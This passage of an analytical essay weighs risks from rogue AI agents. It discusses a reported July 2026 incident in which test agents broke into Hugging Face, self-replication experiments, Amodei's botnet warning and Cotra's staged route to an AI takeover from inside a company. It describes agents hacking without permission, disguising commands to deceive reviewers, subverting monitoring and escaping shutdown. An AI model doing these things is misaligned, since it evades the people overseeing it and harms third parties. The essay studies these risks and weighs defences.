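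But these attackers have not had the strongest models. The hacking operations Anthropic found used its weaker models, which had safeguards, and none used Mythos or Fable. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. By contrast, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model without the usual filters.

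Human attackers are therefore more numerous and more determined, but a rogue agent inside an AI company may be more capable than any system a criminal can get. Open-weight models narrow this gap after some months, but each new model a company trains widens it again. During those months, apart from theft or deliberate use by the company or a government, the newest abilities are most likely to reach a victim because the model does something its developer didn't permit.

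## Could an AI copy itself and hold out on the internet?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached systems outside OpenAI, but their models ran on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs. An AI running on machines its developer didn't control would be much closer to a real loss of control, because nobody would have an obvious way to switch it off.

### Amodei's warning

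The best-known prediction of this kind comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

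Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has, he says, advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second is the July attack, in which agents attacked targets without being asked to and sacrificed themselves for the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He also thinks it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

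Amodei's argument assumes agents as misaligned as the July ones but more capable. The increase in ability is easy to believe, but it is less clear why such agents would want a botnet. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and they would have no further use for a botnet once they had passed. To do damage on the scale Amodei describes, agents would need either a more lasting goal or a task that led them to break many things along the way. Misalignment also may not stay the same as ability increases. OpenAI's next model, Astra, behaved much better in the company's follow-up test.

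Some critics think the July attack is a poor starting point for a forecast because the agents had little to overcome. The computer scientist Vishal Misra calls the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax" in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames negligence rather than a super-capable AI. They may well be right about how the agents got out, but Amodei's scenario doesn't require a brilliant escape. A stronger model could also get out because a company was careless.

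### What would taking over the internet involve?

Botnets can already grow very large without AI agents to run them. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Mirai, malware that spread among internet-connected devices ten years ago, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. That is about 0.015% of the world's connected devices, assuming there are roughly 20 billion.

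Numa Dhamani, who heads machine learning at the security company iVerify, considers a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, and expensive even for AI agents. She told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that it is more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. The internet is a patchwork of networks and technologies, so a flaw in one brand of router wouldn't help an attacker break into a bank's mainframe.

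An attacker could still do enormous damage while controlling much less than the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, thinks persistent swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. In 2024, one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. That was an accident, and the firm wanted its customers to recover, whereas a deliberate attacker might try to stop them.

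Amodei's damage figure is therefore easier to defend than his phrase about the entire internet. Even hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, and humanity could recover from it.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says Amodei's prediction "is not a credible warning". He objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the agents would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*).

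Exploitation is the easiest of the three to explain. Criminals have built huge botnets with fairly crude tools, and the strongest models can now find previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. Sabin mentions researchers at the company Calif, who used AI to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking a link.

Keeping control of infected devices is harder, because owners replace them, manufacturers issue updates, and internet providers block suspicious traffic. A botnet that disrupted whole countries would also attract far more attention than one that criminals quietly rent out. AI agents might be able to keep rewriting their malware, as one Russian-speaking espionage group's did, but nobody knows how long that would work if most of the world's defenders were looking for the same botnet.

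The March operation is evidence for both sides of the law enforcement question. Police in three countries acted together, but only after the botnets had spread to millions of devices. A rogue swarm would have no human operators to arrest, but if it ran inside an AI company, the company could shut it down faster than any police force could, provided it knew the swarm was there.

Martin is right that Amodei has given others very little to check. The essay gives no probability and doesn't define "taking over", so in September 2027 people may still disagree about whether Amodei was right. But the lack of a published plan is only weak evidence that no plan would work, because anyone with a detailed plan would have good reason not to publish it.

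### The hardware a model needs

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once a company had deployed it, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers on the internet. Johnson contrasts this with the view of Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Tait says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild, because they need extremely expensive machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and essentially exist only in data centers.

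Some arithmetic supports him. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so we can use a round figure of one trillion parameters (another name for the weights). Stored at one byte each, they take up about 1,000 GB. A server with eight AI chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB, so the model fits, with a little room left for the text it is working on. The model is over sixty times too big for a good home graphics card, which has 16 GB, and would still be over thirty times too big if each parameter were compressed to half a byte.

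Splitting the model between 63 hacked home computers would not help much. Each computer would hold one slice, and data would have to pass through all the slices in turn to produce each word or word fragment. If each transfer took 0.03 seconds, one fragment would take about two seconds and a reply of 1,000 fragments about half an hour. An agent may need hundreds of replies to finish a task. A reply would also fail if any of the owners turned off their computer.

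A smaller model, with 30 billion parameters at half a byte each, takes up 15 GB and just fits on the home graphics card. Anyone can download models of about this size, but they are much weaker than frontier models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, and those are generally too big for one card as well. A model running on a gaming computer would be further behind.

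Tait's "zero chance" still goes too far. The machines may exist only in data centers, but many data centers rent them to anyone who pays. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $576 a day, which many criminal groups could afford. A thousand such servers would cost over half a million dollars a day. The hardware requirements make Coxon's scenario of thousands of copies on other people's computers very unlikely, but they don't rule out a few copies on rented servers. The copies would also need the model's weights, and sending 1,000 GB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. A company that watched its outgoing traffic would have a fair chance of noticing the transfer.

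None of this applies directly to Amodei's botnet, because the devices in a botnet don't have to run the AI. A hacked camera needs only a small program that accepts commands. The model could stay in its developer's data center and direct the cameras from there.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model runs outside its developer's control | A copy of its weights, and data-center servers to run them | The developer may notice the copying, and whoever owns the servers can switch them off |
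| A weaker model runs on hacked computers | An open-weight model, and computers with good enough graphics cards | The model is less capable |
| A frontier model directs a botnet from inside the data center | Internet access, and many vulnerable devices | The developer can end the run |

The last arrangement is closest to what happened in July, and it involves no self-copying. If the developer ended the run, the programs on the cameras could keep following their last instructions, but they would no longer have a capable model to help them adapt when defenders responded.

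### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have tested how well models can copy themselves, but the significance of a result depends on what the researchers supplied. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divided the process into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping it running there. The institute tested five models on many separate tasks rather than on the whole process at once. The models could rent cloud computers and extract weights from systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

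A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their team at Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown tests, gave each agent access to a network with vulnerable computers. To succeed, an agent had to break into one and start a working copy of a model there, along with its scaffolding and prompt.

| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Success rate |
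|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |

Progress was fast. Among the previous generation of models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none. The models in the table are several months old, so current ones would probably do better.

The two frontier models copied Qwen, a family of open-weight models, rather than themselves. To copy themselves, they would first have had to steal their own weights from their developers' servers, which nobody tested. The experiment also supplied target computers that were vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model. An AI spreading across the internet would have to find such machines itself, and the cameras and routers that make up most botnets are often vulnerable but nowhere near powerful enough.

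The result for the smaller Qwen model is the most worrying. The model has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single A100, a data-center chip with at least 40 GB of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 13.5 GB and fit on a home graphics card, although compression might make it worse at hacking.

Air and colleagues also found that a successful copy could attack a new target and make further copies. Whether this leads to an outbreak depends on how many suitable targets each copy can attack before somebody removes it. With a 33% success rate, a copy that gets two attempts makes two thirds of a new copy on average, and the outbreak dies out after about three copies, including the first. With six attempts, the number of new copies doubles each round and passes 1,000 after ten rounds. The experiment measured the success rate but not how many attempts a copy would get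 on the real internet, which depends mostly on defenders and on how common suitable machines are.

### Keeping a copy running

A copy also has to stay online. Today's agents depend on computing that a person or company provides, and they stop when the provider cuts it off. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that an AI that bent the rules could find a way to run on a cloud provider's hardware, either by paying for the service itself or by running without the knowledge of the people paying. It could then hack more hardware or look for sources of money such as Bitcoin, and people couldn't unplug it, he said.

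The provider could shut it down, though, if it knew which servers to switch off, and unpaid bills would have the same effect. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs very little to run, while a swarm of AI agents constantly needs models and computing power. The developer of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and even an open-weight model needs computing power that somebody has to pay for. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

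A rogue agent could weaken this constraint by stealing access to AI services, as criminals already do. Stolen access tends to last only until the victim notices the bill, so the agent would have to keep finding new victims. Each theft would give defenders another chance to discover the agent.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines how malicious agents could obtain money and computing power. IAPS expects such agents to spread advanced hacking abilities to criminal groups and states with fewer resources. It treats lasting loss of control over a rogue agent as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to deserve serious attention. That seems about right for agents on the open internet, which would have to hide, find money and avoid defenders all at once.

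### Staying inside the AI company

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, is more worried about agents that never leave. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that frontier agents would probably be capable within six months of setting up a lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company. This means that agents would run on the company's own computers, out of its control and without its knowledge. She described how that could lead to a takeover:

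1. Agents establish a hidden presence in the company and keep it going.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that might expose them.
3. The company continues to develop more capable models. The agents draw these into the group and try to make sure that they share its interests.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls both the company and the development of future AI.
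5. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on the same systems, which lets the group seize power.

Her six-month forecast covers only whether agents will be able to carry out the first stage. She has also said that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was giving her impression of how far the agents' behavior had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

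Cotra's route avoids most of the problems with the botnet. The weights and the data-center chips are already in place, and the company pays for the electricity. The agents need to defeat only one organization's defenses rather than the whole internet's, and many of them would be insiders in the security sense because the organization has given them legitimate access.

The company can switch off its own machines at any time, so the agents would have to stay hidden. The July agents were not very secretive. Cotra accepts this, but thinks they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised one command as another. These attempts were small and fairly obvious, but people reviewing the agents' work would have relied on the same records. The investigators did not see agents succeed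 in altering records afterwards.

What happened in July gives less support to the third stage, which requires several generations of models to share a goal. The July agents mostly shared a test. The agents that later reused their keys inherited access, but not necessarily a goal. A newer model might also report the older agents to the company, although hardly any of the July agents considered telling a human.

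The last two stages depend on how much people choose to hand over to AI. A company that let AI agents write its code but kept people in charge of its security systems would be harder to take over than one that automated both. These stages also again assume that AI could overpower humanity, but more through years of misplaced trust than through superhuman hacking.

### Sovereign agents

Cotra's route starts inside a company and Aguirre's starts on rented hardware, but both lead to agents that keep themselves running and that nobody controls. Ben Hayum and two colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) write about such agents in *Sovereign Agents* (November 2026). Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes the worry as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

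The distinction matters for the July attack. According to Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a summary written by an AI agent that runs a personal blog, CNAS separates persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that has an end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. CNAS lists seven capabilities:

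- Minimal sovereignty requires an agent to sustain its own hosting and to change its own directives.
- Expanded sovereignty adds acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating agents, resisting shutdown, and self-improvement.

Several of these closely resemble the drives Omohundro described in 2008. He expected them to follow from almost any goal, whereas CNAS treats them as abilities an agent may or may not have, so researchers can test for each one separately.

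CNAS begins with the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from hacking tests. Hermes classes these agents as persistent but not sovereign. Even "persistent" overstates the independence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they never left OpenAI's hardware. CNAS's most quoted sentence is "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The escapes are much stronger evidence that agents can get out of a test than that they can keep themselves running afterward.

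Changing its own directives is probably the easier of the two minimal requirements for an agent to meet. By its own account, the blogging agent did this in a small way that week, when it edited its job description to recover better from failures. It is still far from sovereign, because it runs on a server in someone's house and that person pays the electricity bill. An agent can also rewrite its instructions without adopting survival as a goal, and most of the laboratory evidence is against current models having a stable survival goal.

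Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, argues that a capable agent need not start with a goal of surviving, because a long-term objective may already give it reason to preserve its computing power, money, logins and copies. This is instrumental convergence again, and the argument depends mostly on the agent having a long-term objective.

The essay also warns that nobody can impose alignment on every AI company, so people should expect to share the world with capable, poorly aligned agents that sustain themselves. Nobody can impose it on every individual user either. Someone with an open-weight model and a rented server can use a single sentence to give an agent the goal of surviving, then leave it unattended. This requires no training accident or scheming, only a model good enough to keep finding somewhere to run, so someone may well release the first sovereign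 agent on purpose.

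## Does a more intelligent attacker always win?

Superior intelligence doesn't win every contest. In Bostrom's argument, a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and takes over the world. Warnings about AI hackers often contain a smaller version of this step, in which a clever enough attacker can take over any network. But even a genius can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because a player who makes no mistakes can always force a draw. Networks are far more complicated and their defenders make plenty of mistakes, so the outcome depends heavily on how many openings they can close.

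### Intelligence and power

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power matters more than intelligence, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI could become much more capable without becoming more powerful, as long as people limited what it could access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to set such limits anyway, because a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

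The July attack fits poorly with that expectation, because OpenAI's agents gained access even though nobody at Hugging Face had decided to trust them with anything. Hacking is one of the most direct ways to turn capability into power.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that intelligence and power have always gone together. The most powerful people are not the cleverest, but they can hire clever people. The reply says that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because people also need courage and goals. A computer doesn't need courage, gets its goals from its users, and can hire people and other AIs. It can also run many copies of itself, which the reply compares to a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed.

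These advantages multiply. An AI that found twice as many flaws per hour of work as a human expert, worked ten times as fast and ran as a hundred copies could in principle find 2,000 times as many flaws in the same time. In practice it would find fewer, because the copies would often find the same flaws and any piece of software has a limited number.

The two sides also disagree about whether to compare AI with people alone or with people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the second comparison. The reply objects that this makes them right by definition, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. In chess, Garry Kasparov still argued in 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer, but the reply says the human had stopped helping by about 2013. The choice of comparison matters less than it seems for a network's defenders. A hospital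 needs the AI that protects it to be about as good as the attacker's and to work for the hospital, but it doesn't need its staff to improve on that AI.

### What happens when both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little because an invader can go around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful.

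Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender independently finds *D*, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, they will rarely have found the same ones, and the attacker keeps 9. If each side finds 50, the attacker keeps 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is down to 9 again, and if each finds all 100, nothing is left. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

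In the model, a better tool for finding flaws has the same effect as more investment, so AI could make software less secure for a while and then much more secure. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that both sides' automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender even in the early stage. In the extreme case, if both sides used the same tool and found identical flaws, the attacker would never have a zero-day.

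The model also limits what intelligence can achieve. An attacker that finds all 100 flaws can still use only the 10 that a defender missed. However, this assumes that the defender could find every flaw if it tried hard enough. If 20 of the flaws were too subtle for the defender's tools but not for the attacker's, they would remain however hard the defender tried. A superintelligence facing defenders with ordinary tools might be in this position. Its advantage would be smaller if the defenders also had a superintelligence.

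Zero-days are only one way into a network, and the model doesn't cover tricking an employee into revealing a password. The Belfer Center at Harvard advises against calling all of cyberspace favorable to attackers, because the balance depends on the operation, its goal and the adversaries. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, examines nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI will not have a single overall effect.

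### Slow patches

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, somebody has to write a patch and everyone affected has to install it. We can add this to the model by supposing that, before an attack, the defender fixes only a fraction *f* of the flaws it finds, which changes *D* in the formula to *fD*. The table shows how many flaws an attacker could use in a program that has 100 flaws.

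| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If the defender fixes half or less of the flaws it finds, the number of usable flaws never falls as both sides invest more, so they never reach the later stage in which investment favors the defender.

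The 12% in the last column is a real figure from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. Anthropic uses Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. According to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects to maintainers by November 2, and they had patched 629, or 12%. The models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws. Human reviewers had checked about 6,400 of these and confirmed 94% as real.

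When Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, the security company VulnCheck found that the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws did not add up to that number. Even if the newer figure of 629 fixes is right, about 88% of the reported flaws had no known patch.

Maintainers are patching more of the reported flaws, but not as fast as new ones are reported. On May 22, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a post on Openwall (2026). Between then and November, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of flaws still waiting roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those flaws were reported only recently. Techzine reports that a serious flaw takes an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. AI can help write patches too, but someone still has to check that a patch doesn't break the software.

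A patch protects people who install it promptly, but it can also help attackers target everyone else, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals what was wrong with the old one. Google's threat researchers report that hackers are getting better at using AI to find flaws this way (Greig, 2026). Owners of an old security camera may have no patch to install because the manufacturer has stopped supporting it, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine long enough to update it.

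Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them. If developers add 100 flaws a month and fix 80, the total grows even if their tools for finding flaws are excellent. AI now writes a large amount of new software as well as checking it, and whether it adds more flaws than it helps remove will depend on how carefully people use it.

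### Recorded and exploited flaws in 2026

The public catalog of software flaws has grown very quickly. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by November 13, 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by a different count. According to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

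The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222. If the total doubles while the share stays constant, defenders have to deal with twice as many exploited flaws.

The actual number has probably grown more slowly than this. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports, from VulnCheck's own data, that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. The share of recorded flaws that were exploited must therefore have fallen from about 1.8% to 1.4%, after standing at 2.7% in late 2023. Flaws that people found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, as attackers had exploited 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%.

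Google's figures show a faster rise. Its researchers counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. They attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had patches, rather than to a surge in zero-days.

It is too early to say where the number of exploited flaws will settle, because attackers often take months to use a flaw. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Many of the flaws recorded this autumn have not been public that long.

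The percentage is also hard to interpret, because the catalog has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organizations add entries. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, refuses to calculate it for that reason. A new entry is also partly good news, since the flaw already existed and defenders now know about it. The figures fit the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which both sides find more flaws and attackers benefit, but they don't show how far away the later stage is.

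About 23% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026 were exploited on or before the day they became public. Defenders had at least some warning of the other 77%, so many successful attacks still depend more on defenders being slow to respond than on attackers being unusually intelligent.

### Fast attackers and adaptive ones

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues that AI has not changed the contest much. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, from September 2026, he points out that self-spreading malware was fast long before AI, and a language model is very slow by comparison. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. In 2003, the number of computers infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, fast enough to turn one infected computer into more than 65,000 in just over two minutes.

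Hutchins thinks known defenses stop fast attacks if organizations set them up in advance. For example, criminals who break into one office computer often look in its memory for the password data of an administrator who has logged in remotely, then use it to reach the rest of the network. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps this data in a separate protected area, where even a fast attacker can't reach it. Giving every computer a different administrator password and blocking unnecessary connections between them also help.

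He is much less optimistic about defenses that rely on detecting an attack and responding. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another or gain higher privileges, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A company that needs 30 minutes to contain a break-in loses to the average intruder even if it detects the break-in instantly. Hutchins concedes that attackers were already beating companies like this before AI, so an AI attacker would not need to be superintelligent to do the same.

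His historical examples show that speed is an old problem, but they are less informative about attackers that adapt. SQL Slammer attacked every computer the same way, so a defense that stopped it once would stop it every time, whereas AI agents can try something else when a defense stops them. Hutchins wrote that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, but Anthropic has described a Russian-speaking group whose agents rewrote their malware until security products no longer detected it.

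Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates what varied attacks would do to a network with several layers of defense. If each layer independently stops half of all attacks, an attack gets past ten layers about once in 1,000 tries and past twenty about once in a million. Doubling the layers from ten to twenty therefore offsets a thousandfold increase in attacks, which favors defenders.

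Layered defenses are far weaker against an attacker that learns. If it can reliably get past a layer after beating it once, it can work through the layers one by one. Beating ten layers then takes an average of only 10 failed attempts, and beating twenty takes 20. The network's safety depends on somebody noticing one of the failures and repairing the defenses.

In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers. A layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders notice 5% of attempts. The probability that at least one attacker succeeds is below 5%. But the result is very sensitive to these numbers. With a detection rate of 2.5%, about 70 attackers would be expected to succeed. If one stolen administrator password let attackers skip ten of the layers, over 700 would be expected to succeed even at the original detection rate.

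Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That is reasonable for rival criminals, but the agents in the July attack shared logins and methods freely. On the other hand, he doesn't account for how changing a password or patching a program after one attack keeps out every other attacker who was relying on the same password or flaw.

In the model, speed matters mainly when one side gains more of it than the other. Defenders can slow an attacker by limiting how fast data leaves the network, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and an AI attacker that wanted to stay hidden would have the same reason to be slow.

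Hutchins's advice is most reliable when a defense removes an option altogether, as in tic-tac-toe. It is less reliable when the defense depends on recognizing an attack, because a clever attacker can look for one that nobody recognizes. Even Credential Guard is software and could have flaws, as the hardened operating system in Astra's tests did, so theft that is impossible for today's criminals may only be difficult for a stronger AI.

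### One network or all of them

An attacker only has to be better than one network's defenders to take over that network. A dental practice with an old server and no security staff would lose to a moderately skilled criminal or an AI agent. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's ideas to organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. A shortage of skilled people has limited how many of these organizations criminals can attack, and AI could remove that limit.

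Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that attackers can use a new tool at once, without waiting for an organization to adopt it. They still expect defenders to benefit in the end, as defenders did from earlier automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. But they don't expect a smooth transition. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and today's schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

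A decisive strategic advantage over the whole world requires much more than a long series of such victories. The attacker would have to beat the best-defended networks as well as the worst, and keep control after people noticed. Each early victory would also give the remaining defenders a chance to learn how the attack worked. A hospital that lost its network could rebuild it from backups, and the attacker would then have to break in again, possibly without being able to use the same flaw.

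Two things could make the victories accumulate. Many organizations use the same software, so one flaw could expose thousands of them before anyone responded. An attacker's AI could also stay so far ahead of defenders that they never found the flaws it was using, even after several attacks. Early access to the strongest models gives some defenders a lead over criminals, but not over a rogue agent running on a model that no defender has yet.

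## Do the two views call for different defences?

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because they were willing to and because OpenAI's sandbox did not stop them. Many security practitioners blamed the sandbox, while many AI safety researchers were more troubled that the agents were willing to break in. The two groups often recommend the same precautions but disagree about how much those precautions can achieve and what else is needed.

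### A security failure or an alignment failure?

Horatau (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the attack is familiar to security engineers. OpenAI kept its agents apart, but every agent could reach a shared component that had network access. Web browsers also run untrusted code in sandboxes, and their designers assume that an attacker will eventually get out, so they add other barriers and watch for intruders. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

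Safety researchers focused more on why the agents tried to get out. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who couldn't think what would convince people that misalignment is important if this attack didn't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it.

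Both explanations can be right. If the dentist's billing agent used a password from an old email, deleting the email would have prevented the breach, and so would having the agent ask before using the password. The facts of the July attack therefore can't settle the dispute, which is mostly about what will happen as agents become more capable.

Redwood Research, where one of the attack's investigators works, warned that, as things stand, AIs with the same kind of misalignment will start a cycle of AI improving AI. A reader agreed that a system can do severe harm without a hidden long-term plan, but objected to inferring an eventual takeover from this attack. The reader has a point, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and the premises about an intelligence explosion and AI overpowering humanity need separate evidence.

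Guerrero-Saade, the SentinelOne researcher who blamed negligence for the attack, takes the incidents seriously, but he told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He objects to reasoning that AI will be able to hack everything, will therefore control everything, and will therefore kill everyone. Both inferences do need much more support, since an attacker who controls a hospital's network does not control its doctors. Carlsmith and Cotra make stronger arguments. Carlsmith treats hacking as one of several abilities that give power, and Cotra's route to a takeover depends heavily on people handing their work over to AI.

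Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Johnson that nobody should accept harmful AI behavior as inevitable. Companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions, look for unusual activity and build in stronger safeguards. He expects these controls to reduce capability and speed somewhat, a problem he considers familiar in cybersecurity. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports a similar view among security experts, who want tighter oversight rather than panic.

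AI companies are under unusual pressure to put capability and speed ahead of security, though the problem itself may be familiar. For example, agents are much more useful if they can download software, but OpenAI's agents got out through the server that supplied their software packages.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The complaint is fair if the word suggests rebellion, but not if it means only that an agent did something its operator had not permitted.

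### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, try to combine the two views. They agree with security practitioners that loss-of-control incidents are mainly a security problem, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think the security methods of 30 years ago are enough for AI agents. They want more investment in AI control, which means limiting the harm an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They are cautiously optimistic that, with the right investment, control can keep up with more capable agents.

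They also think extra money would probably achieve more in control than in alignment. Suppose an agent tries to break out in 2% of its jobs, and the safeguards miss 5% of these attempts. One job in 1,000 then ends in a breach. Halving either percentage would reduce this to one in 2,000, so the better investment is whichever is cheaper to halve. Control looks cheaper to improve at the moment because companies have neglected precautions that already exist. Once companies have adopted those precautions, further progress will cost more, and alignment could become the better investment.

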